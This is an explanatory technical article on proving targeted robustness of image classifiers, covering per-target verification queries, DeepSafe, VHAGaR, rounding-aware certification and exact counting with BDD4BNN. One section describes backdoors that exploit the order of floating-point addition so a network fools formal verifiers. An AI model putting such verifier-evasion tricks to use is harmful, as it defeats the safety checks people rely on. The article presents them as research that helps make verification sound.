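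Affinity sets have no direction, which makes them a poor fit for the traffic light. A set containing red and green allows a green light to be read as red, but also a red light to be read as green. To forbid the three costly errors (red to yellow, red to green and yellow to green), the designer cannot put any two colours in the same set. The requirement then becomes ordinary local robustness, even for green lights, which have no costly targets under (d).

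The definitions also differ in whether they use the true class. Conditions (a) to (d) start from an input whose true class is known. Leino and Fredrikson deliberately avoid this so that a deployed system can certify new, unlabelled pictures. But like every definition that ignores the true class, theirs accepts a red light that the network reads as green throughout the region.

### Choosing the region

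A requirement also depends on the inputs it covers. Local robustness makes sense only if every input in the region truly belongs to y, whereas condition (a) makes sense as long as no input in the region truly belongs to t. A few extra pixels can close the top of a 4 and turn it into a real 9, but it takes many more to turn it into a real 0, so a designer can reasonably use a wider region for 4 to 0 than for 4 to 9. If the wider region includes images that are no longer 4s, (a) is the right condition, since (b) would still require the network to rank 4 above 0 there.

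To choose regions, Gopinath and colleagues group known inputs by similarity and split the groups until each contains only one class. They keep only the densest groups and centre a region on each, with a radius equal to the average distance of the group's members from its centre. They assume that every input in such a region has the same true class, which is plausible for a dense group.

For the aircraft network, which has five inputs, they grouped the data by straight-line distance. Their verifier could not handle that distance, so they used the sum of the absolute changes to the five inputs instead, with the same radius. The resulting region fills only about 5 per cent of the original ball's volume. They note that a proof then covers only this smaller region.

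A region can also keep some inputs fixed. Zhang and colleagues consider regions in which only certain pixels may change, which suits a problem such as dirt on a known part of a lens. If 10 pixels of a black-and-white image may change, the region contains 1,024 inputs. The developers of the aircraft networks advised Gopinath and colleagues that a counterexample was more likely to be valid if the other aircraft's heading and both aircraft's speeds matched nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. When Gopinath and colleagues fixed these three inputs at typical values, two of the six regions with counterexamples had none left.

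ViTaX allows changes only to a subset of pixels, which it selects for their influence on t's score. Its definition requires only that some suitable subset exist, and the empty subset qualifies whenever y outscores t on the unaltered picture. A result therefore means very little without the list of pixels that were allowed to change. Wang and colleagues also say that their method gives no automatic guidance on how large a change to allow, so someone who knows the application has to decide.

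### A procedure for choosing a condition

These steps lead from a feared error to a condition that a verifier can check:

1. List every wrong answer that would lead to the same harmful action. Wang and colleagues use the example of a stop sign read as a 60 km/h limit. A car that reads the sign as a 50 km/h limit won't stop either, so the target set should contain all the speed limits.
2. Decide whether any other wrong answer is acceptable. If none is, use local robustness. If some are, use (a) for each target on the list.
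3. Choose a region that contains the changes expected in use and no input that truly belongs to a target class.
4. If the verifier gives a range of scores for each class, try (c) first, then (b). Success with either one proves (a).
5. If (b) fails, run the network on the counterexample. If the answer is a listed target, (a) is false. If it is some other class, (a) is still undecided, and the verifier has to check it directly.

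When the goal is to count violations rather than prove that there are none, (a) is the right version to use from the start. Every input has exactly one answer, so the counts for all the classes add up to the size of the region. Under (b), the input with scores of 3, 4 and 5 would be counted twice, once against t and once against k.

### What the requirement leaves open

Every condition about a single target allows the network to misclassify the input as a third class. Wang and colleagues' core condition therefore doesn't establish that the classification "remains y", although they sometimes describe their guarantee that way. If y scores 3, t scores 1 and k scores 5 throughout the region, (c) holds even though every answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the guarantee may not extend to other classes.

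Whether this matters depends on which other wrong answers are possible. For a green light that must not be read as red, the only other wrong answer is yellow, which the designers have accepted. In a system with dozens of road signs, the other wrong answers may include some that nobody considered when listing the targets.

A network can meet the requirement and still be useless. One that labels every picture "red" never classifies a red light as green, and it satisfies all four conditions for red lights if red's score is always well above the others. But a car that relied on it would also stop at green lights. The requirement therefore has to come with a separate test of how often the network correctly classifies unaltered inputs of every class.

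## Proving that no input in a region reaches the target class

To prove that a network never classifies an input in a perturbation region as the target class t, a verifier searches the region for an input that the network could classify as t. If the search rules out the whole region, the property holds. A per-target query is one such search, for one region and one target.

### The parts of a query

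A query has three parts. The first describes the region, for example by giving each pixel a lowest and a highest value. The second describes the network, with an equation for each of its units. The third states the opposite of what the designer hopes to prove. For condition (b), that is

s_t(x′) ≥ s_y(x′)

An input that satisfies all three parts is a counterexample. If no such input exists, (b) holds, and the network classifies no input in the region as t.

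The ReLU units make this search difficult. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise ("off"), so it is linear in each state. If the state of every unit were fixed, the query would be a list of linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations of states, too many to try one by one.

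### A network small enough to check by hand

This invented network has two inputs, two ReLU units and three classes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

s_y = h1 + h2
s_t = h1 − 0.5
s_k = 2·h2 − 0.5

The region is the square where x1 runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5. At its centre, where x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, both units output 1. The scores are 2 for y, 0.5 for t and 1.5 for k, so the network predicts y.

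The easiest check for t is condition (c), which compares separate score ranges. In this square, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between 0 and 2, and so do h1 and h2. So t's score lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and y's between 0 and 4. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. Neither unit's input is negative in the square, so y's score is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which has a tighter range of 1 to 3. The two ranges still overlap between 1 and 1.5, and since both are exact, condition (c) is false here.

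Subtracting the scores before working out the range gives a different result:

s_y − s_t = (h1 + h2) − (h1 − 0.5) = h2 + 0.5

The h1 terms cancel. A ReLU's output is never negative, so the score for y exceeds the score for t by at least 0.5 everywhere. The query therefore has no solution, and the network never predicts t.

For k, the same subtraction gives h1 − h2 + 0.5, which equals 2·x2 + 0.5 in this square. This is negative when x2 is below −0.25, so the network answers k in a quarter of the square. For example, when x1 is 1 and x2 is −0.5, the scores are 2 for y, 0 for t and 2.5 for k. Local robustness therefore fails, but targeted robustness against t holds, which is the guarantee the designer needs if k is a harmless error.

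### Three ways to answer a query

Some verifiers pass the query to a general-purpose solver. Gopinath and colleagues used Reluplex, which solves the linear part first and handles the on/off rule of a ReLU only when necessary. It can often skip this step for many of the units.

Another option is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be whole numbers. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, describe the encoding used by the tool MIPVerify, which gives each ReLU a switch, a, that is either 0 or 1. Take a unit whose input v lies between −1 and 3, and call its output z. The encoding is

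z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ 3a, z ≤ v + (1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third conditions force z to be 0, and the second then requires the input v to be 0 or less. If a is 1, the second and fourth force z to equal v. These are the two states of a ReLU. The time to solve such a program can grow exponentially with the number of switches. The verifier can leave out a unit's switch when it can show that the unit's input never changes sign in the region, which is partly why small regions are easier. In the worked network, neither unit needs a switch.

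Bound propagation is faster. It starts from the ranges of the inputs and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. The simple version ignores which units depend on the same inputs, as happened above with the separate ranges for y and t. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the simple version computes a range of −5 to 7 for an output whose true range is −1 to 3. The symbolic version avoids this by keeping formulas in the original inputs for as long as possible, so that shared terms cancel. To benefit from this, a verifier can add a final layer that computes y's score minus each rival's score, and find the range of each difference. This checks (b) instead of (c).

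A ReLU that may be on or off has no single linear formula, so bound propagation encloses its output between two straight lines. For an input v between −1 and 3, the upper line can be 0.75·(v + 1). At v = 0 this line gives 0.75, but the true output is 0. Such errors add up over many layers, and the method may fail to prove a true property. The method remains sound because the lines always enclose the true output.

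If the limits from this quick calculation are inconclusive for the whole region, a branch-and-bound verifier divides the problem into smaller ones and calculates new limits for each. In the worked network, y's lead over k ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 over the whole square. Splitting the square at x2 = 0 settles the upper half, where the lead is at least 0.5. The lower half remains undecided, with a lead between −0.5 and 0.5. At the middle of the lower half, where x1 is 1 and x2 is −0.25, the network gives a tie, which already violates (b). A slightly lower x2 gives the answer k.

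Verifiers can also split on the state of a ReLU, handling the "on" and "off" cases separately. Each split removes one pair of enclosing lines, so after enough splits the calculation is exact. According to Szász and colleagues, these tools differ mainly in how they choose the splits and solve the resulting cases, and much of their speed comes from running partly or fully on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. The competition ranks tools over many kinds of problem, so its winner may not be the fastest on a particular network and target.

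### Which target to try first

A single counterexample for any wrong class shows that a network is not locally robust. A strategy called eager falsification therefore starts with the class most likely to provide one.

Gopinath and colleagues rank the targets by their scores at the centre of the region, highest first. Their solver usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists, so a good first guess can save a lot of time. They don't report how much time the ranking saved.

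Wan and colleagues use symbolic bound propagation to calculate the highest score each target might reach anywhere in the region, then rank the targets by that score. They drop any target whose highest possible score is below y's lowest, because condition (c) already excludes it. An existing verifier then checks the remaining targets in order and stops at the first counterexample.

Wan and colleagues tested this on 100 images of handwritten digits, using three verifiers and three networks. The times below are for MIPVerify on the smallest network, which has two layers of 24 units and classified 99 of the images correctly. The times with ranking include the time spent ranking. They don't give the unit of the allowed change, but it is probably one step of brightness out of 255.

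| Allowed change per pixel | MIPVerify alone (seconds) | With ranked targets (seconds) | Speed-up | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.20 | 2.33 | 36 times | 96 |
| 3 | 275.48 | 71.02 | 3.9 times | 93 |
| 5 | 526.75 | 348.49 | 1.5 times | 85 |
| 7 | 764.89 | 692.73 | 1.1 times | 53 |
| 11 | 1,217.51 | 1,211.29 | 1.005 times | 19 |

The paper's headline speed-up of 36 times is therefore the best case. Most of the saving must come from dropping targets beforehand rather than from the order in which the rest are checked. At the smallest allowed change, the network was robust on 96 of the 99 images, and for a robust image the verifier has to clear every remaining target, whatever the order. As the allowed change grows, the score ranges widen and fewer targets can be dropped.

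With larger changes, some runs were slower than before, by up to 24 per cent for Neurify, one of the other two verifiers. But on the smallest network Neurify proved more images robust, for example 49 instead of 44 at a change of 7. Neurify stops without a result after a fixed number of refinement steps, and Wan and colleagues explain that it reached this limit less often when it checked the targets in a good order.

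Stopping at the first counterexample is a mistake if the designer cares about one target. In the worked network, k can score up to 3.5 and t only up to 1.5, so the procedure would try k first, find a counterexample and report that the network is not robust. It would never examine t, the target it could have excluded. A designer with a list of forbidden errors should run a query for each one and skip the permitted errors. Using quick score limits to drop targets still saves time.

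### DeepSafe: clusters of aircraft data and digits

DeepSafe runs its per-target queries in regions around the dense, single-class groups of inputs described earlier. To form these groups, Gopinath and colleagues start with k-means, a method for grouping similar points. It picks k starting centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Standard k-means ignores class labels, so one group may contain several classes.

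DeepSafe therefore first runs k-means with k set to the number of classes, then reruns it inside every mixed group with k set to the number of classes in that group. In the paper's drawing of stars and circles, the first round produces two mixed groups, and further rounds split them into three groups of stars and two of circles.

DeepSafe runs one query for each wrong class in the region around each of the densest groups, where density is the number of members divided by their average distance from the centre. The queries are independent, so they can run at the same time. Gopinath and colleagues warn that if the training data are unrepresentative, the group's label and the network's prediction can match but be wrong for part of the region.

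Their switch from straight-line distance (L2) to the sum of absolute changes (L1) depends on an inequality that the paper states backwards. It says the L1 distance is never larger than the L2 distance, but it is never smaller. For example, if one input feature changes by 3 and another by 4, the L1 distance is 7 and the L2 distance is 5. Their conclusion is still correct because any input within L1 distance r is also within L2 distance r, which means the region they checked lies inside the original one.

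Gopinath and colleagues ran their main test on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. Its networks take five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and output one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The system has 45 networks, each for a fixed combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Gopinath and colleagues tested one of these networks, which they describe as having 300 ReLU units in each of eight layers. However, Wan and colleagues describe a five-input, five-output network from earlier Reluplex tests as having 300 hidden units in total, so the figure of 300 per layer may be a mistake.

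The data contained 2,662,704 labelled inputs, which DeepSafe divided into 7,100 clusters and 146 single inputs. Reluplex had a 12-hour limit for each of the 40 densest clusters.

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proof for every wrong piece of advice | 18 |
| Proof for some, no answer in time for the others | 9 |
| No answer in time for any | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| Not explained in the paper | 4 |

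The nine partial results show the benefit of querying each target separately. A single query covering every wrong piece of advice could not have returned a proof for these clusters in the time available, because some targets were still undecided. But the paper doesn't list which advice it ruled out in each case, so readers can't tell whether the proofs cover the most dangerous errors, such as a strong turn in the wrong direction.

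In two of the published counterexamples, the network made an error of that kind, advising a strong left turn where the correct advice was strong right. The system's experts accepted the published counterexamples as valid but considered them borderline and not important.

The 18 full proofs don't give a success rate for the whole network, because the 40 clusters are about 0.6 per cent of the total and Gopinath and colleagues chose them for their density. The proofs also don't cover the inputs between clusters.

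On MNIST, DeepSafe divided 60,000 digits into 4,524 clusters and 3,029 single images, and examined the ten densest clusters. In eight of them, every wrong digit could outscore the right one. In the other two, every wrong digit could do so except the one with the lowest score at the centre. Gopinath and colleagues don't say whether the solver ruled out that digit or ran out of time. The digit clusters averaged fewer than 13 images, compared with about 375 inputs in the aircraft clusters, so the data give weaker support for the assumption that everything in a digit region has one true class, although the researchers did inspect the counterexamples as images.

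### A guarantee for every input of a class

Each of these proofs covers only one region, and a new picture from a car's camera will almost certainly lie outside every region checked. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built a verifier, VHAGaR, to give guarantees for all inputs at once. Such a guarantee has to allow for some small changes altering the answer, because every useful classifier has boundaries between its classes, and an input right next to a boundary can cross it after a tiny change.

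VHAGaR therefore leaves out inputs on which the network is unsure. The confidence of an answer is its score minus the highest score of any other class. For a source class y, a target t and a permitted type of change, VHAGaR looks for the smallest bound δ that makes this true:

for every input that the network assigns to y with confidence of at least δ, and every permitted change, the new answer is not t

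This extends condition (a) from one region to all inputs above the bound. The source class here is the network's predicted class, so a red light that the network confidently classifies as yellow counts as yellow.

In the worked network, suppose a change can lower x2 by up to 0.25 and leaves x1 unchanged. This lowers x1 + x2 and raises x1 − x2 by up to 0.25 each, so y's lead over k falls by at most 0.5. The change therefore cannot produce the answer k on any input with a confidence above 0.5. An input with x1 at 1 and x2 just below 0 has a confidence just under 0.5, and the change can make its answer k, so 0.5 is the smallest possible bound. The earlier proof for t relied only on h2 never being negative, which is true for every input, so no change of any size can produce the answer t. The bound for t is as close to zero as the computer's precision allows.

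Solvers can't check the definition directly because it covers infinitely many inputs. VHAGaR instead solves an ordinary optimisation problem. It searches for one input and one permitted change that switches the classification from y to t, maximising the classifier's confidence in y before the change. The bound lies just above that maximum.

The program contains two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input. In the first copy, y must lead every other class by at least δ. In the second, t must beat every other class. Two copies need twice as many ReLU switches, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of switches, so the program can take far more than twice as long to solve.

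VHAGaR saves time by linking the two copies. If the change only blackens one pixel, every unit that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one switch can serve both. VHAGaR also runs an attack that adjusts up to 10,000 inputs at once, step by step, to make the network more confident in y while keeping a permitted change that produces t. The most confident success gives a minimum for δ, so the solver can ignore anything lower. In tests on two networks that classify digits, VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times faster with both techniques than without them.

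A designer can ask about one target class, a set of harmful target classes, or every wrong class. VHAGaR solves a separate program for each target and takes the highest of the resulting bounds. The solver can also stop early and report a range. The lower end comes from an actual input that the classifier labels t after a change, and the upper end is a confidence above which the solver has proved that no such input exists.

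With three hours per program, the average gap between the two ends was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The paper doesn't give the unit, but these figures are probably differences in raw score. Converting the results in its main tables to raw scores gives averages of about 1.8 and 170, while leaving them as percentages of the highest possible confidence gives about 3 and 212.

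The comparison with Marabou is less impressive than it looks, because Marabou returns only yes or no for a given δ, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had to add a search over values of δ to obtain a bound. In every test in the main tables, Marabou's upper bound exceeded the highest confidence the network could reach, so it guaranteed nothing. VHAGaR's ranges were usually narrow, but some were wide. For one type of brightness change to pictures of clothing, the range ran from 17 to 52 per cent of the highest possible confidence.

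The bounds for different pairs of classes can differ greatly. On a digit network with 550 units, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen considered blackening a 5 × 5 pixel square near the centre of the image. The bound was 2 for turning a 5 into a 4, and 13 for turning a 5 into a 0. A 5 with a confidence of 8 is therefore safe from becoming a 4 under this change, but has no guarantee against becoming a 0. A single bound covering both targets would be 13, which would not show that this 5 is safe from becoming a 4.

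A high bound may cover very few real images. On the same network, the highest confidence on any image in the data set, averaged across the digits, was only 30 per cent of the highest possible. The bound was 93 per cent for shifts of one to three pixels, and between 49 and 59 per cent for changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, so these guarantees apply mostly to artificial inputs. The bound of 13 per cent for changes inside a 3 × 3 square is low enough to cover some real digits. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen include meaningless noise among the inputs because nobody has a formal description of which images are meaningful, which makes the bounds safe but often higher than a designer would need for real pictures.

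VHAGaR also handles only small networks so far. The tested networks had between 20 and 2,077 units, and many programs for the harder types of change were still unsolved after three hours.

### Proofs about exact arithmetic, networks on real machines

The proofs above all assume a particular kind of arithmetic, usually exact. To build the networks that misled every verifier, Szász and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and added a hidden trigger that depends on how the machine adds numbers. One trigger adds up 512 ones, adds a huge number, and then subtracts it. In this order the result is 512. If the machine adds the huge number first, the ones disappear in rounding, the result is 0, and the network starts giving wrong answers.

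The order of addition can depend on the software library, the processor and even the number of images processed at once. One of the backdoored networks classified 0.11 per cent of the test images correctly when a graphics processor handled them one at a time, and 98.11 per cent when the same processor handled them in batches of ten.

All ten verifier set-ups that Szász and colleagues tried detected the problem in that network. Six of the ten missed a better-hidden trigger, which activated in one of eight computing environments. All ten missed the trigger with the 512 ones, as well as one that reacts to the number of digits the machine stores. The trigger with the 512 ones didn't activate in any of the eight environments, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect it, because listing every order of addition that a complex system might use is very hard. A proof about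 a single target has the same weakness, since a trigger could also make the network answer t.

These attacks require control over the network's construction. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. It examines a quick check that compares y's lead over each rival with L × ε, where ε is the size of the change and L limits how fast the lead can shrink. If the lead is larger, a change of size ε or less can't make the rival win. The check treats each rival separately, so a designer could use it for t alone.

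Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary image networks he examined, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, his search found no counterexample to any test image's certificate. The search can miss counterexamples, so false certificates may exist at those distances. Still, the results suggest that accidental rounding errors are a much smaller problem for such networks than deliberate tampering.

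He then modified the digit network by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but on a computer the large numbers produce large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the check still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the stated distance that the network classified differently. With a similar modification to a network for small colour photographs, 7.9 per cent of the certificates were false.

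He solves this by requiring a larger lead. The new check calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the stated distance, and certifies an image only if y's lead covers this as well. It rejected every certificate that his searches had refuted, and still takes only milliseconds per image. On most of the networks it certified only slightly fewer images than before. The drop was larger on the colour photographs, but measuring the network in higher precision before deployment recovered most of it. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier is a separate program without such a proof.

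The method is for fully connected networks and assumes a known number format and rounding rule. This fits the prediction by Szász and colleagues that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the machine to be sound in practice. They suggest using a machine that always adds in the same order and a verifier that exactly follows that order and the machine's rounding rules. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores a fixed number of digits after the point and makes it possible to limit the rounding error.

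With a per-target query, a designer can have the verifier compute the smallest lead of y over t, instead of only a yes or no. In the worked network this lead is 0.5, and single-precision rounding would shift the scores by less than 0.00001, far too little to invalidate the proof. In a large network, the designer still has to bound the rounding errors before treating a positive lead as safe. Murray's modified networks show that normal accuracy on test images is no evidence that these errors are small.

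## Counting exactly how many inputs land in each class

A failed per-target query gives the designer one counterexample, but not a count. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an answer often means little, because a misclassified input almost certainly exists somewhere in the region. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds that safety standards for autonomous vehicles specify failure rates. A designer can compare a count, but not a yes-or-no answer, with a permitted failure rate.

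BDD4BNN, the tool from the 2021 paper, counts exactly how many inputs in a region a network assigns to each class. It works only on binarized networks, whose simple structure makes exact counting possible.

### Networks with only two values

In a binarized network, all weights and internal signals are +1 or −1, so each weight takes one bit of memory instead of 32 or 64. Fast operations on bits replace most of the arithmetic, so these networks suit small devices. The inputs here are black-and-white images, whose pixels also have only two values.

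Each unit in such a network checks whether enough of its inputs match its weights. Suppose a unit has n inputs, and m of them have the same sign as their weights. Each match adds 1 to the unit's sum and each mismatch subtracts 1, so the sum is 2m − n. The unit adds a constant b, then subtracts μ, divides by σ, multiplies by α and adds γ, all of which are fixed after training. It outputs +1 if the result is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. When α is positive, the output is +1 exactly when

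m ≥ ½ × (n + μ − b − γσ/α)

Since m is a whole number, we can round the right-hand side up to a whole number k, so the unit outputs +1 when at least k of its inputs match their weights. If α is negative, the unit instead outputs +1 when at least a certain number of inputs do not match. If α is zero, its output never changes.

For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a unit that outputs +1 when −x1 + x2 + x3 + 2.7 is at least 0. If m inputs have the same sign as their weights, this expression equals 2m − 3 + 2.7, so one match is enough. The unit therefore outputs +1 if x1 is −1, x2 is +1 or x3 is +1, which covers seven of the eight possible input combinations.

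The last layer gives each class a score, and the comparison between two classes has the same form. Units that have the same weight for both classes cancel, and each remaining unit counts towards one class or the other. Class t beats another class if enough of these units count towards t. With ten classes, the network assigns an input to t when t wins all nine comparisons. The count for t is the number of violations of condition (a), so a count of zero proves that the condition holds.

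The conversion also helps with the rounding problem. If the device stores each threshold k as a whole number, it only has to count matches, and the order in which it adds them doesn't affect the result.

### From conditions to a count

BDD4BNN turns each of these conditions into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no tests that represents a set of inputs. Each node tests one bit, and the result leads to another node or to an end point, which is 1 if the input belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. Every path tests the bits in the same order, and the diagram stores identical parts only once.

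This sharing keeps the diagrams small. For "at least two of these three bits are 1", the diagram has four question nodes. After two bits, the path for "1, then 0" and the path for "0, then 1" meet at the same node, because in both cases the third bit must be 1. In general, "at least k of n" takes k × (n − k + 1) question nodes. For at least 50 of 100 bits this is 2,550 nodes, although more than 6 × 10^29 inputs satisfy the condition.

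To count the inputs in the set, a program starts from the end points and works backwards, labelling each node with the number of ways to reach 1 from it. The label on the first node is the total. The time this takes depends on the number of nodes, which can be far smaller than the number of inputs.

An invented network has five input bits, and the region allows at most two flips. The region contains 16 inputs: 1 unchanged, 5 with one flip and 10 with two. The network outputs t when at least two of the first three bits have flipped. With a limit of two flips, an input classified as t must have flips at positions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, and nowhere else. The target count is therefore 3, and the target rate is 3/16, or 18.75 per cent.

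For a real network, Zhang and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. They build a diagram for the region. "At most r flips" is also a condition of the "at least k" kind, since it means that at least n − r pixels stay the same.
2. They build a diagram for each unit in the first layer and combine them into one that links every image in the region to the layer's outputs.
3. They work out which patterns of outputs actually occur, pass only those patterns to the next layer, and repeat the process.
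4. They build one diagram for each class from the conditions in the last layer, link it back to the original images, and count its solutions.

The third step is essential. A region of 5,051 images can produce at most 5,051 patterns in the first layer, whereas 50 units have 2^50 possible patterns. When Zhang and colleagues left this step out in 2023 on two networks with 100 inputs, every attempt ran out of time or memory, even with only two flips allowed. With the step, the smaller network took less than a second.

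Building a separate diagram for each class also suits targeted robustness, because a designer who cares about only one target class doesn't need the other nine diagrams.

### The neighbours of one handwritten 9

The appendix to the 2021 paper lists full counts for a network called P8, which has 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 units. Zhang and colleagues trained it on handwritten digits they had shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, and it classified 71.1 per cent of the test images correctly. The table shows how P8 classifies the images near one picture of a 9. P8 classifies the original picture correctly.

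| Answer | At most 2 flips | At most 3 flips | At most 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (correct) | 4,088 | 134,761 | 2,778,068 |
| 8 | 429 | 17,141 | 661,904 |
| 4 | 459 | 10,518 | 411,798 |
| 7 | 9 | 955 | 75,933 |
| 5 | 9 | 1,636 | 63,901 |
| 6 | 51 | 729 | 61,127 |
| 0 | 4 | 960 | 31,828 |
| 2 | 2 | 51 | 3,395 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All images | 5,051 | 166,751 | 4,087,976 |

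Inputs within two flips land in seven of the nine wrong digit classes, with between 2 and 459 inputs in each. The digits 4 and 8 account for 888 of the 963 errors.

A count of zero proves that no image in the region is classified that way. Flipping up to four pixels never makes the network classify this 9 as a 1, and flipping up to three never makes it choose 3. With four flips, the network classifies 22 of more than 4 million images as a 3, or about 1 in 186,000. Someone who tested 10,000 images picked at random from that region would have about a 95 per cent chance of missing all 22.

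The diagrams also show what the images assigned to one class have in common. In the five-bit example, all three inputs classified as t have positions 4 and 5 unchanged. Zhang and colleagues call such shared values essential features. A designer can use them to see which pixels must keep or take a particular value for the targeted error to happen within the region.

Another kind of explanation is a smallest set of pixel values that guarantees an answer however the other pixels in the region vary. For a 784-pixel picture of a 0, Zhang and colleagues let all 28 pixels in the top row change freely, which gives more than 268 million images. The network classified all of them as 0, so the smallest set was empty and the top row had no influence on the answer.

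### Weighting the counts by cost

A designer can multiply each count by a weight for how harmful that error is. Suppose, with invented weights, that classifying the 9 as a 4 has weight 1 and classifying it as a 0 has weight 200. Within two flips, the total harm is 459 × 1 = 459 for the 4s and 4 × 200 = 800 for the 0s. The 0s account for more of the harm, even though the network outputs a 4 more than a hundred times as often as a 0.

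Exact counts also show how much the comparison depends on the harm assigned to each error. Within two flips, the 0s do more total harm only if reading a 0 is more than about 115 times as harmful as reading a 4. Within three flips, the count for 0 rises to 960 and the break-even ratio falls to about 11. A designer unsure whether the ratio is 50 or 200 therefore can't tell which error matters more within two flips, but within three flips the 0s matter more at either ratio.

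These totals treat every image in the region as equally likely. About 96 per cent of the images within four flips have exactly four flips, so the four-flip rate mostly describes those images. If real damage usually affects one or two pixels, that rate may be misleading.

The designer can correct for this by subtracting each count from the next. For example, 411,798 − 10,518 = 401,280 images with exactly four flips become a 4. The designer can then give each group its own probability. If every pixel flips independently with probability p, a particular image with j flips out of 100 pixels has probability p^j × (1 − p)^(100 − j). Real damage such as a smear affects neighbouring pixels together, so it would need a different formula.

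An attacker who can search the region thoroughly needs only one image that works, so the relevant penalty is that of the worst reachable error, here 200, however rare that error is. The count matters for an attacker who can only guess. Within two flips, random guessing would take about 11 attempts on average to find an image that the classifier reads as a 4, and about 1,263 to find one it reads as a 0.

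### The maximal safe Hamming distance

Designers may also want to know how many pixels can change before the error rate exceeds some limit. Zhang and colleagues call this number the maximal safe Hamming distance. Their search starts at a chosen number of pixel flips, which was three in their experiments. If the error rate there is above the limit, the search removes one flip at a time until the rate is acceptable. Otherwise, it adds flips until one more would push the rate above the limit.

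The search reuses the diagrams it has already built. To reduce the distance, it removes from them the images that are too far away. To increase the distance, it builds diagrams only for the images with exactly one more flip and adds them to the existing ones.

The number of errors can't fall as the region grows, because the larger region contains every input in the smaller one. But the error rate can fall, because the added inputs may be mostly correct. In an invented example, a network answers y when at least two of four conditions hold and t otherwise, and each bit controls one condition. The original input meets exactly two conditions. Flipping one bit either breaks a condition, which changes the answer to t, or satisfies another, which leaves it at y. Flipping two bits can break one condition and satisfy another, which also leaves the answer at y.

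| Flips allowed | Inputs | Answer t | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 31% |

With a limit of 30 per cent, a search that starts at three flips goes down to two and stops, while a search that starts at one flip goes down to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the result "locally" maximal. A distance of two counts as safe even though the error rate within one flip is 40 per cent, so a designer should also check smaller distances.

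In trained networks, the share of inputs read as one wrong class can also rise or fall as more flips are allowed. For P8's picture of a 9, the share of images read as a 4 is 9.1 per cent within two flips, 6.3 per cent within three and 10.1 per cent within four. For a picture of a 1 on a larger network, the share read as a 2 rises from 15.9 to 21.1 per cent and then falls to 17.6 per cent.

If the limit is zero, the starting point makes no difference, because enlarging a region can't remove an error from it. On P8, the safe distance for the picture of a 9 is 0 with a limit of zero and 1 with a limit of 3 per cent. There are 101 images within one flip, so between one and three of the 100 single-pixel changes must cause an error.

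A limit of 3 per cent can permit millions of errors at larger distances. P8's picture of a 0 is completely safe up to two flips. With a 3 per cent limit, the search had reached six flips when it ran out of time. About 1.27 billion images lie within six flips, so the limit permits up to roughly 38 million errors.

The published definition adds up the errors into all the wrong classes, but the same search works with the count for a single target class. The designer can then set a stricter limit for a serious error than for a mild one. For the picture of a 9, P8 is safe up to three flips if the result must never be a 3, but the safe distance is at most one flip if it must never be a 0.

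### What limits exact counting

Zhang and colleagues ran BDD4BNN on eight of their larger networks, using ten images for each and a limit of eight hours per run. The largest network had 784 inputs and 200 hidden units. BDD4BNN finished all 80 cases with up to four flips, 75 with five and 48 with six. The other runs ran out of time or memory.

The number of images in a region is a poor guide to how long the region takes to process. One network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers, none wider than 50 units, took an average of 6.6 seconds to process a region of 15.7 billion images. Another network, with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, took about 24 minutes to process 4.1 million images.

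The width of the layers seems to matter more. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared two networks with 784 inputs at up to four flips. The network with four hidden layers of 50 units each took 38 seconds on average. The other had half as many hidden units, but all 100 were in one layer, and its completed runs averaged 1,962 seconds. This is probably because a wide layer can pass on many more patterns than a narrow one.

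Counting over every possible image, instead of over a region around one image, worked only for tiny networks. In 2021, the largest network that BDD4BNN could handle this way had 36 inputs and classified only 27 per cent of test images correctly. BDD4BNN ran out of time on a network with 64 inputs.

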